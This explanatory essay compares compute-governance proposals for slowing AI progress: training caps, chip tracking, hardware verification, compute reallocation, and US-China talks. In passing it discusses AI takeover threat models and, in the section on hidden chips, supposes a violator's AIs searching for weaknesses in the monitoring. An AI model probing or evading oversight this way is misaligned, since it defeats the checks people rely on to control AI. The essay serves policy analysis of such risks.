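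### Why a lever need not be the main cause

Governments slow the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by guarding uranium and plutonium, although a bomb also requires physicists and a design. The physics is in textbooks, whereas enriching uranium takes a large plant that inspectors can visit. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare compute with uranium and name four properties that make it easier to control than data or algorithms:

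- It is detectable. A site like Colossus 2 shows up in satellite images. A new algorithm leaves no such trace, and training data fits on ordinary disks.
- It is excludable, meaning that people can keep others from using it. The American export controls are an example, even though some chips have leaked through. Nobody could take back the transformer after Google's researchers published it, or DeepSeek-R1's parameters after people had downloaded them.
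- It is quantifiable. An inspector who knows the number of chips, their speed and the length of a run can calculate the FLOP fairly closely. Researchers have no agreed unit for good data or clever ideas, and their estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips. Algorithms come from thousands of researchers, and anyone can collect text from the internet.

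The comparison with uranium is imperfect because physics sets the smallest amount of uranium that will explode, while the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this, and also worry about specialised models that need little compute and buyers who get round the controls. They recommend governing only industrial-scale compute.

### The proposals, from strictest to mildest

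In his 2023 TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and large training runs. They would then cap the compute anyone may use to train an AI, at a level he did not specify, and lower the cap over the years as training became more efficient. He favored an exception for AIs that solve only problems in biology and never learn from internet text, but would drop it if it complicated matters. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, he wanted the moratorium to be indefinite and worldwide, with military force as the last resort.

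In a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's governance researchers (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could train another model with that much compute, though existing models could still be used. The halt might last for decades.

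To enforce this, the coalition would trace existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and follow new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025. A calculation shows what a person could do with the largest cluster that escapes monitoring, at 40% utilisation:

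- Speed: 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s
- Time to reach 10^22 FLOP: about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days
- Time to reach 10^24 FLOP: about 160 million seconds, or five years

The chip limit therefore protects the ban by a wide margin but hardly protects the lower threshold. It also conflicts with the advice to leave small users alone, since many university departments own, or would like to own, more than 16 such chips.

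The physicist Anthony Aguirre would allow much larger models. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) starts from the same physical properties of chips and adds that manufacturers can build security into them. He proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP, twice what Grok 4 used, and capping the speed at which an AI system runs at 10^20 FLOP/s, the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The training cap would count the compute behind any AI-written training data, so a distilled model's total would include its teacher's.

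Most of the proposed checks rely on hardware. A quick reply to a signed message could establish roughly where a chip is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender. Chips could be built to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters. They could also stop working after a certain number of operations unless a regulator renewed their licence. Phones already use similar security features, but adapting them to AI chips would still take work.

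The mildest of these plans puts no ceiling on any single model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they use their compute and then shift it away from capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean belong to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. A company would first log every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours. It would then classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to verify. Their example company changes as follows:

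| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count as capabilities compute, which falls from 66% to 20%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the plan would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it used a stricter cap of 15% and started in January 2027. They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

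| Proposal | Limit on training | Limit on running models | Main means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No large runs, then a falling ceiling | No large clusters | Worldwide ban, with force if necessary |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, with monitoring from 10^22 | None on existing models | Chip tracking and inspectors |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | Reports and security features in chips |
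| Larsen and Dean | 15% of a company's compute for capabilities | None | Logs and an outside auditor |

### Caps that have to keep falling

Compute thresholds become harder to set as methods improve, whether in existing laws or in a ban. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take about 4 × 10^21 in five years. That is below even the threshold at which MIRI's coalition would start monitoring, and a 16-chip cluster could do that much computation in about a week.

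Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider it wrong to monitor them. Average rates of algorithmic progress also leave out sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress. They therefore propose banning the research behind such progress as well, along with any research that would make the agreement impossible to verify, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

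Scher and colleagues think a research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. But if Byrnes is right that the dangerous algorithm will resemble the cortex, some of the people governments would need to monitor are neuroscientists working with a gaming chip. Scher and colleagues say the agreement would fail if a method that needs far less compute succeeded.

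The cap could last longer if algorithms improved only at the slower rate that Forethought gives for a fixed budget. After five years, reaching the same ability would still take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the monitoring threshold. A 16-chip cluster would need ten weeks to do that much computation.

Aguirre's cap leaves more room for progress. If the cap stayed fixed and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model trained at the limit in five years would match one trained with 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP using today's methods, nearly 500 times the compute used for Grok 4. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate, but its members would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and researchers currently cannot agree on that.

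### Research on fewer chips

A developer who could not train large models might use the same chips to find better methods through small experiments. Aguirre's cap would not prevent this, because it does not count trial models that people reject. Larsen and Dean's plan would prevent it, because it counts experiments, data generation and running AI researchers as capabilities compute.

Cutting that compute should also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers would have fewer experiments to learn from. Going from 66% of a company's compute to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut. The table shows roughly how much this would reduce research effort under Whitfill and Wu's formula, if the number of researchers stays the same and compute and labour start with equal weight.

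| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 2.1-fold |
| 2.58 | 1.8-fold |

The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour strongly affects whether a software-driven intelligence explosion can happen, but it matters much less for how far a compute limit slows research. Even if researchers can easily make up for missing chips, a 4.4-fold cut in compute nearly halves research effort. The effect is stronger once AI does the research, because the AI researchers run on the same chips. If compute and labour both fall 4.4-fold, research effort also falls 4.4-fold, whatever the elasticity.

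A rough calculation also makes the one-year delay plausible. Suppose that physical compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms save another threefold, and the company loses 4.4-fold at the start:

- Delay if algorithms keep improving at the old rate: log(4.4) ÷ log(15) = 0.55 years, or between six and seven months
- Delay if algorithms improve half as fast, saving 1.7-fold a year: a level that the company would have reached in one year takes 1.94 years, a delay of about 11 months

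The slower research therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the delay. Some companies would have to cut research compute by less than in Larsen and Dean's example. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so reducing research's share to 15% would be at most a 3.3-fold cut.

A percentage cap also allows more capabilities research as the company grows. Anthropic's compute spending rises fourfold a year, so if it cut its spending on capabilities research 4.4-fold, that spending would return to its earlier level within 13 months. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project, argues that a constant percentage cap gains most of its time early, when AI is still fairly weak. The extra months would be more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research.

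That proposal would reserve 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for safety research, whose results would be open to everyone. A company that secretly used the safety compute to improve its models would have to share the improvements with its competitors. As an alternative, the AI Futures Project suggests allowing companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This rule would slow progress least at first and most when each new model was a big improvement.

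### Finding hidden chips

All of these plans fail if enough chips stay hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, uses 10,000 H100-equivalents as the size of facility that outsiders can detect. That figure comes from a single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that scale but does not establish the smallest detectable size. The review also notes that researchers have hardly studied detection when the owner tries to hide the site.

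At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days but would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27. Detecting large data centres might therefore be enough to enforce Aguirre's training cap of 10^27 FLOP, but it would be far from enough to enforce MIRI's ban at 10^24, so Scher and colleagues want to trace the chips themselves. They reject the claim that new production will soon make existing chips irrelevant, arguing that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

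Someone could also spread a training run over many small sites. Training a large model currently requires very fast connections between chips, so a scattered run would be slower and less efficient, but AI researchers might solve this engineering problem. Chips that connect only to approved partners would help prevent scattered runs, provided that manufacturers built in the restriction before the chips were sold or hidden.

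Declared data centres raise a separate difficulty, because outsiders can see the building but not what the chips are doing. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a commentary in The New Indian Express, compares this with the problem of verifying nuclear treaties. The 1963 test ban covered tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor, however, looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

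Engineers are working on ways to verify limits on AI development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to record the data passing between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors have raw evidence of how the owner used the chips. It does not address undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate methods for checking limits on research, ranked by informal judgement. Some are for finding covert projects and others for monitoring declared organisations and chips.

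The auditor in Larsen and Dean's plan would work inside the company with access to its logs, which would make checking much easier. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the version on the plan's website, concedes that the basic method could not withstand a company determined to cheat. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities might really be using 21%, and the cut would be about threefold instead of 4.4-fold.

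The two loopholes they worry about most are compute outside the company and capabilities work that the company labels as something else. To make mislabelling riskier, each report would describe perhaps 30 supposedly harmless projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

Detecting a violation may not be enough if it takes too long. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* discusses an agreement under which countries would quickly destroy a violator's compute. If detection took several days, an intelligence explosion might already have finished, or the violator might have copied its models elsewhere before its data centres were destroyed. An explosion within days would be far faster than the 17 months in the earlier calculation, but a country that already had millions of expert-level AIs would start from a much more advanced position. It could also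 use those AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring.

The more chips exist, the less time there is to respond. This is also the overhang objection to a pause. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories, and estimate that a country would then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI, and rely instead on strong verification and enforcement.

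### Running models as well as training them

A limit on training does not stop people from running a dangerous model that somebody has already trained. At the earlier estimate of 15 AI workers per H100-equivalent, the 16 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could run 240 workers. That is too few to overpower anyone by numbers but plenty for hacking or helping somebody build a weapon.

Scher and colleagues reply that this is a reason to stop early. If governments wait until a model can cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, they will also have to control inference, which would be more invasive. Scher and colleagues also see early signs, such as reasoning models, that AI is becoming less dependent on huge training runs. They think their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but might not be if governments delayed.

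Aguirre's limit on running speed only partly closes this gap. A single AI system could still use 100,000 H100s, enough to run 1.5 million AI workers, and several systems could each use that many. The limit would be more useful against one very powerful mind than against a large population of ordinary ones.

Larsen and Dean's plan would increase the number of AIs at work. The share of compute used to serve customers would rise from 21% to 52%, so the company could run about two and a half times as many copies of its models for them. This is a drawback for anyone who fears what a large population of AIs might do with so much hardware. But the company would already have released these models, and the extra revenue makes the plan easier for companies to accept.

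Customers might also use their share to do AI research and send the results back. The AI Futures Project would stop companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations. Those rules would not cover a customer that built its own models, so governments would have to extend the limits to any firm that became a serious developer.

### Who controls the controllers

An authority that can find and shut down every large cluster has a great deal of power. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, raised this concern about a different proposal, a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complained that the plan explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who control the kill switch. He also thinks large companies with many lawyers would end up writing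 the rules.

The US government has already used this kind of power abruptly, when the White House shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, through export controls in June 2026. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI #173* that officials objected that people could get Fable to find security flaws by asking it to fix code. He argues that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model useless for programming. The shutdown was still in force a week later.

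Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and they think one to ten people could end up in control. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close and its owners can control it. If superintelligence is decades away, people would live under surveillance long before they needed it for protection.

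Sastry and colleagues discuss arrangements in which several parties must approve a risky training run, so that no government could decide alone. The AI Futures Project notes that a compute limit applies equally to every company, so a government would find it harder to punish a company it dislikes than if officials had to judge each company's risk. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that governments prepare to shift compute away from risky research, but do so only once AI research automation passes a danger threshold. They are not certain that even this would do more good than harm.

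### Slowing down alone

A company that slows down on its own loses customers, investors and researchers to its competitors, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains. Anthropic has tried slowing down on a small scale. In November 2026 its head, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker notes that Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October.

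Amodei wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days before it lets a new frontier model help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days. A mandatory wait would limit how soon a model can do research without limiting compute, so it would lengthen what Ord calls the generation time.

The same problem arises between countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about a partial slowdown, because it would give Chinese models less to copy. It estimates that if Chinese models could not learn from American ones, they would lag by 13 to 14 months, about twice as long as now.

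According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. After a 4.4-fold cut in capabilities compute, American companies would still have 3.6 times as much of it as Chinese companies, assuming both countries had started by devoting the same share of their compute to capabilities. The earlier IAPS figures imply only a fivefold lead, which the same cut would almost eliminate. How much the United States can safely slow down therefore depends on the size of its lead, and estimates of that range from 5 to 16 times China's compute.

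### What governments have done

American chip controls limit compute more than any other policy so far, but officials designed them mainly to keep China behind, and commercial interests favour loosening them. Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) reported that in December 2025 American lawmakers left a limit on chip sales to China out of a defence bill. The chip maker AMD had licences to sell some of its chips there and was prepared to pay the US government a 15% fee on those exports. Such a fee would do little for a government that feared the total amount of compute in the world.

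Pressure to restrict data centres also began for other reasons. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that in mid-August 2026 politicians were talking about public anger over data centres, while the attack on Hugging Face was still a smaller issue. The two concerns merged later. Fist and colleagues fear that the backlash will lead to broad bans on new data centres. Such bans would slow the growth of compute whatever the motive, but they would not affect existing chips and would apply equally to dangerous research and ordinary use.

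The talks between the United States and China are the clearest case of governments responding to the risk of catastrophe. They began badly at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, where the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Later that year, however, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

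Alarm over the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to break into computer systems revived the talks in May 2026. After a summit in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. An expert quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thinks an AI agent breaking into systems in either country is one likely trigger for a warning. Each government would first have to make its companies report such incidents.

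In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had established a dialogue on superintelligence. He also said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He did not mention limits on compute. Existing US controls on compute are one of China's main grievances, so any agreement to cap compute would require persuading Beijing that the cap was not another way to hold China back.
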